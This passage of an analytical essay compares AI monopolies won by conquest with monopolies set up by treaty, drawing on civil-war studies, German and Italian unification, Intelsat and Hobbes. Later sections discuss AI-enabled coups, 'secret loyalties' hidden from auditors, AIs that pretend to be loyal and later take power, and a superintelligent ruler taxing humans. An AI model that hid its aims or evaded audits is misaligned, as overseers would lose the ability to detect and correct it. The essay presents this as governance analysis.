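| Victory by rebels | 33 | 2 | 6% |
| Negotiated settlement | 23 | 5 | 22% |
| Ceasefire or stalemate | 13 | 4 | 31% |

Settlements were nearly twice as likely to fail as victories, since 78% of settlements held, compared with 88% of victories. This is more accurate than Toft's statement that victories were nearly twice as likely to remain settled. The gap depends on very few wars. Five settlements failed, in Angola, Iraq, Lebanon, the Philippines and Sudan. If two of them had held, the settlement failure rate would have been 13%, about the same as for victories.

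Toft then adjusted for whether a war was about identity or territory, how many people it killed, and how quickly. With those adjustments, a victory lowered the chance of another war by about 24 percentage points compared with every other ending, and a settlement raised it by about 27. When she also adjusted for income per person, her results for settlements and rebel victories were no longer statistically significant, possibly because she had income figures for fewer than half of the wars.

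Her most surprising result is how rarely wars resumed after rebels won. She explains that rebels start without the government's army, police force, foreign recognition and power to print money, so the ones who win have usually built an efficient organisation and gained wide support, both of which help them govern afterwards.

Toft's example is Uganda, where the National Resistance Army took power in 1986 after a war that killed between 100,000 and 300,000 people. The new government gave senior posts to leaders of rival parties, took soldiers from the defeated armies into its own, and set up village councils to which every adult belonged. The country was fairly stable afterwards, apart from a long insurgency in the north. But President Yoweri Museveni lifted his ban on other political parties only in 2005, and he was still president when her article came out.

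If Toft is right, rebel victories last because of the organisation and support rebels need to win and how they treat the losers. A company or government that won an AI race would have shown that it was good at building AI, but it could have done that without support from anyone outside its project. Toft's figures for government victories, which failed almost as often as settlements, may therefore be a better guide than those for rebel victories to how long the winner's monopoly would last.

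### Why the comparison may mislead

The main doubt about these figures is that wars ending in a deal were probably different from the start. A side that can win outright has little reason to negotiate, so settlements tend to come in wars that neither side could win. In Toft's data, wars that ended in a settlement had lasted 173 months on average, compared with 66 months for wars that ended in victory. They had also killed about twice as large a share of the population, although that difference could be due to chance. A country that has fought that long without a winner may well fight again even if its leaders sign a settlement.

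Toft's results did not change when she accounted for a war's length, which answers part of the objection. But it is harder to measure how evenly matched the two sides were, and this probably affects both how a war ends and whether it starts again. Ideally, researchers would compare wars that ended differently for reasons unrelated to the fighting.

One such reason, Howard and Stark argue in *How Civil Wars End* (2018), is that the end of the Cold War changed what powerful governments saw as the proper way to end a civil war. Of the civil wars that ended between 1946 and 1989, about 55% ended in victory. Between 1990 and 2001, only 18% did, while 38% ended in a settlement and the rest petered out. From 2002 to 2013, victories rose to 22% and settlements fell to 32%. On their account, powerful governments pushed for talks in the 1990s, then became less willing to deal with groups they called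 terrorists after the attacks of September 2001.

If outside opinion decided many of the endings, the settled wars were not simply the hardest ones, and Toft's comparison is fairer than it looks. But she is also partly comparing two periods. Two-thirds of her settlements date from the 1990s, when the superpowers had lost their main reason for arming rival sides, while most of the victories are older.

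Estimates of how often civil wars resume also depend on definitions. Yılmaz's *Breaking the Cycle of "Civil" Violence* reports that 77 of the 144 civil wars that had ended since 1945 (53%) had relapsed by the end of 2004. In Toft's data, only 19 of 117 (16%) resumed. Definitions that change the overall rate this much could easily change the gap in relapse rates between deals and victories as well.

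Toft also compared changes in countries' level of democracy, on a scale from −10 to 10. Five years after a settlement, countries had gained nearly five points on average, but after 20 years they were almost six points below where they had started. Countries where rebels won were more than two points better off after 20 years, and countries where the government won became slightly more repressive. The 20-year figure for settlements is weak evidence because it covers at most eight of them. Her data on this question stop in 2002, so the figure can include only wars that ended by 1982.

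These studies give some support to Wagner's claim that peace lasts longer after a victory than after a negotiated settlement, though less than the raw percentages suggest. Licklider's finding about genocide is a reason not to assume that a lasting peace is a good one.

### Terms that help a deal last

If a deal is the only option, its terms may affect how long it lasts. In *Institutionalizing Peace* (2003), Hartzell and Hoddie studied the 38 civil wars between 1945 and 1998 that ended through negotiation. They distinguished four kinds of power that former enemies can share or divide: political, territorial, military and economic. Their best-known claim is that peace is more likely to last when an agreement covers more of these kinds. In a companion article, *Civil War Settlements and the Implementation of Military Power-Sharing Arrangements* (2003), they looked at 16 agreements to share or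 divide military power and found that peace was more likely to last when the parties fully carried out those terms.

It is hard to tell whether merging armies helps former enemies get on, or whether those who already get on well are the ones who manage to merge their armies. *The Duration of Civil War Peace Agreements* (2009) starts from nearly the opposite premise to Hartzell and Hoddie, that agreements will be shorter-lived if their terms require the government to give up more and are harder to carry out. Sceptics also warn that power-sharing deepens the divisions it is meant to manage. Scholars disagree about how often power-sharing has happened. James Fearon and David Laitin counted only nine cases after civil wars since 1945.

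Fontana, Kartsonaki and colleagues (2020) tested whether peace is more likely to last when an agreement includes more kinds of power-sharing. In *The dataset of political agreements in internal conflicts (PAIC)*, they coded 286 agreements from 1989 to 2016 and repeated Hartzell and Hoddie's later analysis. Violence was slightly less likely to resume within five years after agreements with more kinds of power-sharing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

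When Fontana and colleagues tested each kind of power-sharing separately, seats on commissions and similar bodies stood out. Agreements that gave these seats to the main groups had a little over a quarter of the risk of renewed conflict, at any given time, of agreements that didn't. Sharing positions in the army was associated with nearly three times the risk, though the statistical evidence for this was weaker. Fontana and colleagues suggest that commissions work because governments often set them up early, and because politicians can leave unpopular decisions to them and avoid the blame.

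This result is tentative. Fontana and colleagues tested nine provisions, so one might look important by luck, and they recorded the parties' promises rather than their actions. They also left out territorial self-government, which Hartzell and Hoddie had counted. The groups that distrust each other most may also be the ones that insist on seats in the army. Still, the study is a reason to take joint inspection and safety bodies seriously in an agreed AI monopoly, even though voting shares get more attention.

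### Italy and Germany

Civil wars take place inside one country, but the rivals in AI include separate states. Italy and Germany became single states between 1859 and 1871, through different mixes of force and consent.

In Italy, the kingdom of Piedmont took Lombardy from Austria in 1859 with French help, and the small states of central Italy then voted to join it. The south came in by conquest. Giuseppe Garibaldi's volunteers overthrew the king of Naples in 1860, and Piedmont's army marched through papal territory to meet them. In the plebiscite that followed, by the official count, 1.3 million people on the southern mainland voted for union and about 10,000 against. Voters had to cast their ballots in public, into separate urns for yes and no. Within a year, the new government was fighting a rebellion in the south that tied down about 100,000 soldiers at its height. The government ran the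 whole country centrally, under Piedmont's constitution.

Prussia beat Austria and its German allies in 1866 and annexed several of those allies, including Hanover. Saxony had also fought for Austria, but it kept its king and joined a federation. The southern states joined by treaty in 1870, during a war with France. Bavaria kept its own railways, its post office and, in peacetime, command of its army. The Prussian chief minister, Otto von Bismarck, also helped secure Bavaria's consent by secretly paying its indebted king, who wrote the letter offering Prussia's king the imperial crown. The money came from the fortune Bismarck had confiscated from the king of Hanover.

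Prussia had about three-fifths of the new empire's people but only 17 of the 58 votes in its federal council. Fourteen votes could block a change to the constitution, so Prussia could block one alone, and Bavaria, Saxony and Württemberg could block one together. The United States would have a much larger share of the votes in MacAskill's project than Prussia had in the council.

In a 2006 book, the political scientist Daniel Ziblatt pointed out that Prussia built a federation and Piedmont did not, although Prussia was stronger compared with its neighbours and so might have been expected to conquer rather than bargain. He explains this by the condition of the states that joined. Most of the German states had constitutions, parliaments and officials who could collect taxes and keep order, so Prussia could make a deal with them and leave them to govern. The Italian states outside Piedmont were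 much weaker, and some collapsed almost at once, so Piedmont had nobody it could rely on to carry out a deal.

Two cases can't prove a general rule, but the argument plausibly applies to an AI treaty. A founder with its own engineers and data centres could do part of the project's work, which gives the leader a reason to share control. A founder that gave up that expertise when it joined might keep its votes but lose most of its importance.

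Both unions survived, so this pair doesn't show that consent makes a union more durable. The German states kept some self-government through military defeat and a revolution in 1918, but the Nazi government took it away in 1934. The danger to self-government came from people who controlled the central government, not from a state that wanted to leave.

### Why states rarely merge by choice

Fully voluntary unions are rare. In a 2011 book, the political scientist Joseph Parent argued that states give up their sovereignty only under extreme pressure, because an alliance usually protects them while requiring less sacrifice. He thinks they unite when they face an intense threat that endangers them all about equally and that they can't deal with separately. His successful examples are the United States and Switzerland. Gran Colombia, which covered much of northern South America, broke up after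 about a decade, and Norway left its union with Sweden in 1905. That union is a doubtful example of a voluntary one, since Norway accepted it in 1814 after a short war with Sweden.

The danger that an AI might escape human control fits Parent's conditions fairly well, because it could harm every country. The danger of losing a race falls mostly on whoever is behind, so it does not fit them, and a government in the lead would have little reason to merge its project with anyone else's.

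In a 2009 book, Chad Rector asked why states that want to cooperate would choose a federation over an alliance or a customs union. He argued that a small state that reorganises its economy or army around a larger partner becomes vulnerable to the partner's threats to leave, so it refuses to cooperate unless it gets a federal constitution that makes leaving damaging for the partner too. Rector uses this to explain why Prussia built Germany largely by contract, and why Buenos Aires did the same in Argentina.

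By this argument, the smaller founders of MacAskill's project would be right to insist on more than votes, because a break-up would hurt them more than it would hurt the United States. The plan to put half of the computing power in their countries would reduce this imbalance, since the United States would also lose something valuable. If American negotiators moved those data centres home to save money, they would remove one of the main reasons for smaller countries to join.

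### Intelsat from monopoly to private company

MacAskill told Intelsat's history in a report he wrote with Rose Hadshar for Forethought. In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. Comsat, the company Congress created to run the American side, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any other country had signed up. But the American government wanted to impress developing countries in its competition with the Soviet Union, and thought a shared system would do this better. Another reason for the shared system, an international monopoly, was to prevent a private monopoly by the telephone company AT&T, whose network would probably have served only rich countries.

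European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, realised they lacked the technology, and negotiated as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The parties signed interim agreements in 1964, two years after the American law that started the process. They based votes on expected telephone traffic, which for the United States included calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

| | Interim terms, 1964 | Definitive terms, in force from 1973 |
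|---|---|---|
| American votes | 60.1% at first, never less than 50.5% | No more than 40%, whatever its traffic |
| Who ran the system | Comsat | Intelsat itself, after a transition that ended in 1979 |
| Members' regional systems | Forbidden | Possible, through an agreed procedure |

Under the interim terms, the United States could block anything, but it needed another 12.5% of the votes for fourteen kinds of important decision. That figure fell to 8.5% for budgets, contracts and launches if members did not agree within 60 days. Canada, Japan and Australia held exactly 8.5% between them, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not prevent them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

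The system worked. Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, started in 1971 but stayed small, and Intelsat had a near-monopoly on international satellite communications for more than a decade.

The other members had accepted American control in 1964 because the United States promised to renegotiate. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the United States traded later influence for speed and control of the early choices, such as the type of satellite. The new talks began in 1969 and took more than two years. The United States lost its majority, as it had expected.

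Intelsat then faced competition from its own members, which built domestic satellite systems in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s. In the 1990s, fibre-optic cables took over most direct telephone links. Rivals in rich countries forced Intelsat to cut its prices there, and its rules against price discrimination required it to charge poor countries the same low prices. Rich countries lost interest in supporting Intelsat, and the end of the Cold War removed much of America's reason to support it. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

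Intelsat is good evidence that a leading country will sometimes share control of an important technology without much pressure from its partners, and that it will keep a promise to give up its majority. It is much weaker evidence that a monopoly by agreement can last. Members had free access to all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data, which probably helped some of them compete with it later. They could give up the monopoly because extra satellite companies did little harm, whereas the point of an AI monopoly would be to prevent extra developers.

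### What would be different with AI

In Intelsat, power moved from the strongest member to the others, as everyone expected. An intelligence explosion could instead move power toward the strongest member. Forethought recognises that the United States may be less willing to trade away later influence if its dominance is growing. Even if it signed an agreement, it might refuse to give up its majority in the second round of talks. Intelsat's members never faced this commitment problem.

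Satellites were also easier to share because members could pool commercial satellites while their armies built separate, secret ones. Even then, American export rules limited what Intelsat could learn from military systems. An AI that can do almost any work has no obvious commercial part to separate. In one respect, though, America's partners are better placed now than in 1964, when the United States needed them for radio frequencies and ground stations but not for the technology itself. Today it depends on Taiwanese chip factories and Dutch chipmaking machines. Those countries would have to use this leverage early, since it would shrink if the United States built its own industry or already had enough chips to reach AGI.

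Parts of the civil-war evidence may overstate the risk that an AI treaty would fail. The treaty's members would not have fought one another for 14 years, and they would remain separate countries. They would not have to disarm and trust a shared government with their lives, which may be what makes peace after a civil war so fragile. But the race could restart if the treaty failed. If the race were as dangerous as the treaty's supporters believe, a failure rate of one in five would be alarming.

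The evidence on victories needs the opposite correction. Defeated groups could rearm, which is one reason 17% of the wars that governments won started again. An AI monopolist that had seized its rivals' chips and copied or destroyed their weights would leave them much less to rebuild from, at least until training became cheap. Wagner's reason for expecting victory to last would therefore be stronger for AI than for any war in Toft's data.

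Toft's explanation for the success of rebel victories would be weaker for an AI monopoly won by conquest. Past winners have usually needed the people they beat. Saxony's army fought against Prussia in 1866 and beside it in France four years later, and Bismarck would have had a harder war without it. Italy's new government wanted taxes and conscripts from the south, and conscription helped drive men into the rebellion. Uganda's victors used their former enemies as soldiers, and their expanding army grew food for the population. These needs gave the defeated something to withhold and the winners a practical reason to include them.

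If AI replaced soldiers and workers, the defeated would have little leverage from refusing to fight or work, and a winner who excluded them would run much less risk of another war. That peace could last longer than any in these studies, and it would count as a success by Toft and Licklider's measure, which is whether the fighting resumed.

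## How each kind of monopoly would be likely to use its power

A peace can last for decades and still be miserable for the people living under it. How an AI monopoly would treat them depends partly on who holds it, whether the holder needs anything from them, whom the AI obeys, and how careful the project is.

### Who wins a race and who gets a seat

Among projects racing with similar talent and chips, the one that tests least is the most likely to finish first. To turn its lead into a monopoly, the winner must also be willing to stop everyone else, by sabotage or force if necessary. Suppose ten projects are equally likely to get far ahead, but the heads of only two would disable their rivals. If one of the other eight gets ahead, it leads for a while and others may then catch up. A monopoly by conquest arises only if one of the two gets ahead, so it would always belong to someone willing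 to override everyone else, even if such people are rare.

Someone who gained a monopoly by conquest would not necessarily be a tyrant. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists several motives for seizing power with the help of AI, including personal glory, an ideology, and the belief that holding back would allow a catastrophe. Someone with the last motive might disable his rivals because he thought one of them was reckless, and then govern mildly. But he would have learned to override people whenever he thought the stakes were high enough, and once he controlled superintelligence, he would often think they were.

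A negotiation picks its members for reasons other than trustworthiness. Forethought chose its nine founding countries for their intelligence ties and chip industries, not because they had shown they could be trusted with superintelligence. They are all democracies, which helps, but a deal that needed China's signature would have to include whoever governed China. A negotiation does screen out a government that wants all the power and expects to win, since it would rather race than sign. But one that expects to lose has an excellent reason to sign and wait for a better chance.

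A treaty also cannot choose its members' future leaders, and a presidency that comes with a share in controlling superintelligence may attract more ambitious candidates. Davidson and colleagues suggest that leaders might consider seizing power only when they see a clear opportunity. If so, safeguards that make a takeover hard may also keep ordinary politicians from wanting one, but they would come too late to deter a conqueror, who has already seized power.

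### Why rulers have needed their subjects

In chapter 19 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes observes that anyone who governs also looks after himself, his family and his friends. When the public interest conflicts with his own, he usually puts his own first, so people do best under a ruler whose interests coincide with theirs. Hobbes thinks a monarch is such a ruler because his wealth and strength come from those of his subjects, whereas a corrupt member of an assembly may gain more from treachery or civil war than from general prosperity.

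A conqueror might govern better than a joint board because he would bear the whole loss if the project suffered. A delegate to the board could gain by steering contracts to a company in his own country, even if that hurt the project. But this argument works only if the conqueror's wealth depends on the people he rules.

In 1993 the economist Mancur Olson made a similar argument about bandits. A bandit who roams from village to village takes everything, because he will soon move on. A bandit who settles in one place and keeps others out gains more by taking a regular share, because people go on producing if they can keep some of what they make. He may even pay for roads and order if they raise output enough. Olson called this stake in the whole economy an encompassing interest. In 1996 he and Martin McGuire argued that a ruling majority would take even less than a settled bandit, because its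 members also earn their living in the economy they tax.

That favours an agreed monopoly, at least for its own voters. But Olson's bandit behaves well only if he expects to stay. A dictator with AI guards could expect to rule for life, whereas the members of Forethought's project would have to renegotiate within five years of reaching AGI. A government that expected to lose influence in the renegotiation might take what it could beforehand.

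The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues explained rulers' conduct differently in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). In their theory, a ruler serves the people whose support he needs to stay in office. If he needs only a few generals and officials, private rewards are the cheapest way to keep them loyal. If he needs millions of voters, he can't afford to bribe them all, so he provides things that benefit everyone, such as schools and safety.

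A dictator whose AI replaced generals and officials would need almost nobody's support. The governments in an agreed monopoly would still need their voters, but so would an elected government that had won the race outright. If governments serve the people they need to stay in power, an American monopoly gained by conquest might treat Americans about as well as an agreed one would, for as long as American elections stayed fair. The advantage of an agreed monopoly is that if elections failed in one member country, other members would still have voters to answer to. Neither arrangement gives any government an electoral reason to serve people who live elsewhere.

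### When AI does the work

In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) argues that owners and workers have always depended on each other, and that advanced countries built welfare states partly to head off revolution. If AI and robots did the work and the fighting, he argues, their owners would no longer need workers. They would have a reason to dismantle public education and no reason to pay for a universal basic income. In the worst case, they might see no reason for most people to exist. Carvalho calls this a tail risk and thinks AI could also bring great abundance and freedom. He thinks the bad outcome could come about through a series of short-sighted adjustments, without a conspiracy.

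*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025) applies Olson's reasoning to a superintelligent AI ruler that doesn't care about people, and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. The AI wants zinc that belongs to humans, who can't punish it or escape. It can buy the zinc, take all of it, or take a share every year as a tax. Taxing is always better for the AI than buying, because it gets the zinc without paying for it.

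Let S be what the AI gets by taking everything in the first year, and s what it gets in each later year, when people have little reason to produce. Let T be the yearly tax, and let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be how much the AI values a gain next year compared with the same gain now. Taxing is at least as good as taking everything when

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T.

The left side is the value today of next year's loss from taking everything, and the right side is the AI's extra gain this year. If S is 100, s is 10 and T is 40, the AI will tax if δ is at least 0.67. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it has no natural lifespan, so he thinks it would rule as a "rational autocrat". He warns that training AIs to care only about the short term could therefore make a powerful one more destructive.

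The people in this model might not be happy. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery, and concludes that a patient owner would give slaves food, health care and education if these raised their output enough. A human dictator would probably be less patient than Thompson's AI, because he could die or lose power. But unlike the AI, he might care about people.

Thompson's result depends on the ruler wanting something that people make. He argues that it would, even if the AI could make zinc better than they can, because its time would be worth more on harder problems. But people also use land, energy and materials that the AI could put to other uses. Thompson's inequality leaves this out, and adding it changes the answer. If taking everything also frees resources worth R to the ruler every year, taxing is at least as good only when

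δ(S − s) ≥ S − T + R.

| Yearly value of the resources people use (R) | Lowest δ at which the ruler taxes |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0.78 |
| 20 | 0.89 |
| 30 or more | No value of δ is enough |

A patient ruler has reason to protect people only while the tax they pay, minus the little they would produce anyway, is worth more than the resources they use. Carvalho thinks people might stop learning skills that AI already has, until it became cheaper to replace them even at the tasks they were relatively good at. The tax they pay would then shrink. A ruler with powerful robots could therefore have Hobbes's and Olson's reasons to govern well in the first years of a monopoly and lose them later.

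After that, people would depend on the ruler's goodwill, although a little might be enough. The world economy produces more than $100 trillion a year. If AI made it a hundred times larger, giving every person $10,000 a year would cost less than 1% of output. A dictator who cared only slightly about other people could keep them all comfortable, which is probably the best reason to hope that a conquered monopoly would be tolerable. But he could stop paying, and he might attach conditions, such as silence. An agreed monopoly would depend on the goodwill of more people, so it would matter less if one leader changed his mind.

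### A chief executive, a president or a board

If the ruler no longer needs people, it matters a great deal whom the AI obeys. Davidson and colleagues describe how an AI could become loyal to one person without anyone openly planning it. In one scenario, a company trains an AI to replace its senior engineers. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical requests, but managers say this would hurt productivity, so the AI follows any legal instruction. In another, an army buys robot soldiers during a crisis and trains them to obey both the law and the head of state, without saying which comes first. Some of the robots then follow illegal orders.

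*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes a danger even earlier in the process. In its scenario, a company executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to a new model that nobody outside the company is using. Without oversight, they begin to use it to gain power for themselves.

Human staff sometimes refuse orders. In 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal, and the attorney general and his deputy both resigned rather than do it. The third official in line carried out the order, but the resignations showed the public that something was wrong. An AI trained to obey the president would have fired the prosecutor without protest. Davidson and colleagues expect AIs to know less about current events than people do and to be easier to fool, so even an AI trained to put the law first might help a plotter.

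An agreed monopoly could train its AI to obey only a board of its member governments. To stop anyone from controlling the AI by misreporting the board's votes, each government could sign its vote with its own secret key, and the AI could refuse to act without enough valid signatures. This would be an advantage over a single ruler, who would need only his own signature. The signatures would not protect anyone from the board itself, so the AI would also have to refuse certain orders even from a majority, such as an order to rig a member's election.

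A conqueror would have a related problem, since he would probably not train the AI himself. If he were a head of state, the engineers who built his AI might have made it loyal to their own chief executive, and there would be no rival project left to check it.

### Whether nine governments would find a secret loyalty

Davidson and colleagues use the term "secret loyalty" for an AI that appears to serve an institution while flexibly working for someone else, as a spy would. They think the most likely culprit is the head of a leading AI company. If AI systems had replaced most of his engineers, he could tell them to make the next model loyal to him, and nobody else would need to know. Each model would then help make its successor loyal, and an army that eventually bought one would have a system that secretly worked for him.

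This would be hard to do now because it would take a lot of technical work and colleagues would probably notice. Researchers have already trained models to hide their aims until a particular moment, but Davidson and colleagues describe the deception so far as basic and easy to discover. Auditors can test a model on huge numbers of inputs, study the activity inside it, and search its training data and code, and these methods may keep improving. Davidson and colleagues worry mainly that auditors will have weaker AI than the company they are auditing, or won't be allowed to see enough.

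Nine governments that distrust one another would have strong reasons to look for secret loyalties. If each had a 20% chance of finding a particular one, and their chances were independent, at least one government would find it about 87% of the time. But if they all used the same tools and saw the same documents, they would tend to miss the same things, and their combined chance might be little better than 20%.

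An AI monopoly makes the second case more likely. The members would have given up their own frontier projects, so the best AI they could use to audit the model would be the project's own, which might have the same loyalty. Davidson and colleagues think the risk of a coup is significantly higher when only one project builds frontier AI, and they advise governments to avoid centralising development unless this is necessary to reduce other risks. They also recommend that armies buy AI from several suppliers, which would be difficult if only one project could make the best AI.

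The members could reduce this problem by hiring two companies and having each audit the other's models. They could also keep older models, trained before anyone had a good chance to corrupt them, to check new ones, although an old model might not be clever enough to find what a new one was hiding. Each government would need its own experts with full access to the training data. That access would make leaks more likely and give spies more ways in, and any of the experts could try to insert a loyalty into a model.

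A government that found one might also keep quiet and demand a favour from the culprit. With nine governments looking, there would still be a good chance that at least one would speak up, whereas under a conqueror nobody outside the project would be looking.

### Caution, delay and shared blame

An AI monopoly is supposed to give its holder time to be careful. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes how a single project run by the American government could use that time. Technical staff as well as leaders could call an emergency pause. Before each new stage, the project would have to argue that continuing was safe, and a board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, could refuse. The people who measured risks would be separate from the people who managed them. Staff who disagreed with a decision could file a formal complaint anonymously through a representative.

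She also looks for ways to get warnings to top leaders quickly. One model is CRITIC, a system American intelligence agencies have used since 1959 to send urgent warnings to the president. In its first year, it cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. So a project with checks can still pass on bad news quickly. She warns that a careless central project might do more damage to national security than leaving AI to private companies.

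A conqueror could adopt all of these rules, but he could also drop any of them whenever it stopped him from doing what he wanted. His staff would know that, and might tell him what he wanted to hear.

A joint board has other weaknesses, several of which Hobbes listed in chapter 19 of *Leviathan*. Assemblies can't take advice in secret, and they can reverse yesterday's decision because a few members stayed at home. In times of great danger, they hand their power to a temporary dictator. Hobbes thought that such dictators had kept the power for good more often than regents had taken it from child kings. Members of an AI project might hand over their power in the same way at the start of an intelligence explosion, if voting seemed too slow and one government offered to take charge for a few months. This seems more dangerous than ordinary bureaucracy, because those months would matter most.

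Voting can also prevent mistakes. Under MacAskill's proposal, deploying a model would need the agreement of at least six of the nine founders. Suppose each government judges a model wrongly 30% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A single ruler with the same skill would approve 30% of dangerous models, while the nine voting together would approve about 2.5%. The nine would also approve slightly more of the safe models, about 73% compared with 70% for the single ruler.

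The advantage would mostly disappear if all nine founders relied on one safety report from the project, because a mistake in it would mislead them all at once. Busy governments might well do this, each assuming that another had checked the details. If something then went wrong, nobody would clearly be to blame. A single ruler couldn't shift the blame to others, but nobody could punish him either. A treaty could partly solve this by requiring each founder to publish its own assessment before the vote.

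### If the AI escapes control

Under either kind of monopoly, the AI itself might end up in charge. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) uses the name "extinction doctrine" for the view that superintelligence is possible, may well arrive soon, and could destroy humanity. People who hold this view may care less about which humans win than about whether any humans keep control.

Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a project may not be able to learn this by trial and error, because losing control of an AI more powerful than its makers would be irreversible. She wants the project to keep estimating how hard the problem is. It is a good sign if methods for preventing deception keep working as models get larger, but if they don't, the project should be ready to give up on building AGI quickly.

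Very powerful AI would be harder for a conqueror to give up than for a monopoly formed by agreement, since he would need it to defeat his rivals. Davidson and colleagues think a plotter would probably not use an AI that was obviously out of control. But he might use one that pretended to be loyal, and if his coup succeeded, the AI would take power from him later.

They also note that a secret loyalty closely resembles an AI's own hidden aims, and many of the same tests could be used to look for both. A project that let several governments search for secret loyalties would therefore also be more likely to notice if its AI were planning something of its own. A leader who wanted an AI loyal only to him would have to keep outsiders away from it, and would lose that protection.

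Competition between AIs might also help people, and both kinds of monopoly would remove it. Thompson considers a world in which several equally strong superintelligences each control an area and people can move between areas. He calls this a "market for theft", because an AI that takes too much loses its people to a neighbour. He thinks the worst outcome requires an impatient AI and people who can neither punish it nor leave. If a monopoly lost control of its AI, people would have nowhere to go and no comparable AI to help them fight back. They would have to hope that the AI was patient and still wanted something they could make.

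### Counting the people a monopoly represents

The number of people a monopoly represents could affect how it behaves, because a ruler is more likely to overlook interests and moral views that nobody around him shares. Forethought estimates that avoiding a single ruler multiplies the number of people represented by about 100 million, and that including everyone then multiplies it by only about ten.

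The arithmetic is right, but the same measure gives little support to the coalition:

| Who governs the project | People represented | Orders of magnitude above one ruler |
|---|---|---|
| One ruler | 1 | 0 |
| The United States alone | About 340 million | 8.5 |
| The nine founders | About 760 million | 8.9 |
| Every country | About 8 billion | 9.9 |

Adding eight founders to an American project increases the number of people included by less than half an order of magnitude, while adding the rest of the world increases it by a whole one. If the first step justifies a treaty, the second should too. By this measure, replacing a dictator with a junta of ten people is also as big an improvement as adding the seven billion people the treaty leaves out.

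The number of people represented in the project, to the nearest factor of ten, is also a poor guide to how it will treat a particular person. A farmer in Kenya is safer if the Kenyan government has a vote than if the Canadian government does.

Forethought's better argument is that the coalition makes one-man rule less likely, and that a worldwide project might make it more likely. Suppose the coalition had a 5% chance of ending in one-man rule, which would score zero. Its expected score would be 95% of 8.9, or about 8.4. A project that included every country would still score higher unless its chance of one-man rule was above about 15%. Both percentages are invented. If they were right, Forethought would need to show that including every country raises the risk by at least about ten percentage points to justify leaving out most of the world on its own measure.

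Forethought supports its claim that the risk would rise with the survey in which approval of a strong leader or military rule was about half as common in likely member countries as across all 24 countries surveyed. But the respondents were talking about their own countries, and someone might want a strong leader at home but strongly object to a foreign one with superintelligence.

People can like more than one system, so approving of a strong leader doesn't always mean rejecting elections. A figure for 24 countries also depends on how much weight the most populous ones get.

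The survey also polls the wrong people, since governments would cast the project's votes. Checking whether a government holds fair elections is easier than inferring it from its citizens' opinions. Even in the countries that Forethought trusts, nearly a third of people liked the idea of a strong leader or military rule, so the founders' voters would not be a completely reliable defence against either.

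### How a coalition might treat everyone else

An outsider has no vote in an agreed monopoly, so for him it may not differ much from a monopoly gained by conquest. Hobbes says in chapter 19 of *Leviathan* that when a democracy conquers a province and sends a governor, the province lives under a monarchy, even though the people who sent the governor vote on everything. A country that had to obey an AI project without belonging to it would be in much the same position, even if the members ran the project democratically.

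Some agreements in history went badly for outsiders. In 478 BC, Greek cities formed a league against Persia and accepted the leadership of Athens, a democracy. When the island of Naxos later tried to leave, Athens besieged it and forced it back in. In 416 BC, the Athenians demanded that Melos submit, though it had never joined the league. The Melians refused, and after a siege the Athenians killed the men and sold the women and children into slavery. At the Berlin conference of 1884–85, fourteen governments that might have fought over Africa agreed on rules for claiming it instead. No African government took part. The agreement helped keep the peace among those who signed it, but it harmed Africans.

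A coalition may have more reason than a single victor to treat outsiders badly, because members who disagree can settle by giving outsiders less. If two founding members both wanted more computing power, for example, the easiest compromise would be to cut the amount promised to countries that had no vote. A chief executive who had conquered the world would have no nation of voters demanding the first share, and so might treat everyone alike, though not necessarily well.

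On the other hand, a coalition would find cruelty harder to organise and conceal. Nine countries have many journalists, courts and opposition parties, and some members would have trade or family ties with the countries that others wanted to punish. If any major action needed the support of six of the nine founders, any four could block it. A single ruler whose AI did the work would face none of these obstacles. They matter most for extreme acts such as attacking a country, and much less for neglect, which needs no vote.

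A joint project could do great harm through neglect without breaking a promise to respect other countries' borders. Carvalho argues that a country that came to rely on American AI for much of its work could face something like a general strike if the supplier cut it off. Developing countries would have very little to bargain with apart from critical resources such as rare minerals. Their governments would lose income tax as AI replaced workers, and would struggle to tax foreign AI companies, which could book their profits in tax havens.

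Hastings-Woodhouse wants the leaders of a central project to plan in advance how they would use a decisive advantage without violence, without taking away other countries' sovereignty and without provoking retaliation. She thinks this would be very difficult and might be impossible. If it is impossible, she thinks they should turn to diplomacy. Her advice would also apply to a coalition.

Forethought would have the project offer outsiders benefits and reassurances partly so that they don't steal weights or attack it. The project has this practical reason to be generous as long as outsiders can do these things. The reason would weaken as the project's lead grew, which is when outsiders would most need its generosity. The members would also decide which countries stayed in good standing, so outsiders would be safer with something the members could not vote to take back, such as their own switch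 in the data centres. But that would make outsiders partners in the project and bring the members closer to the shared control they had wanted to avoid.
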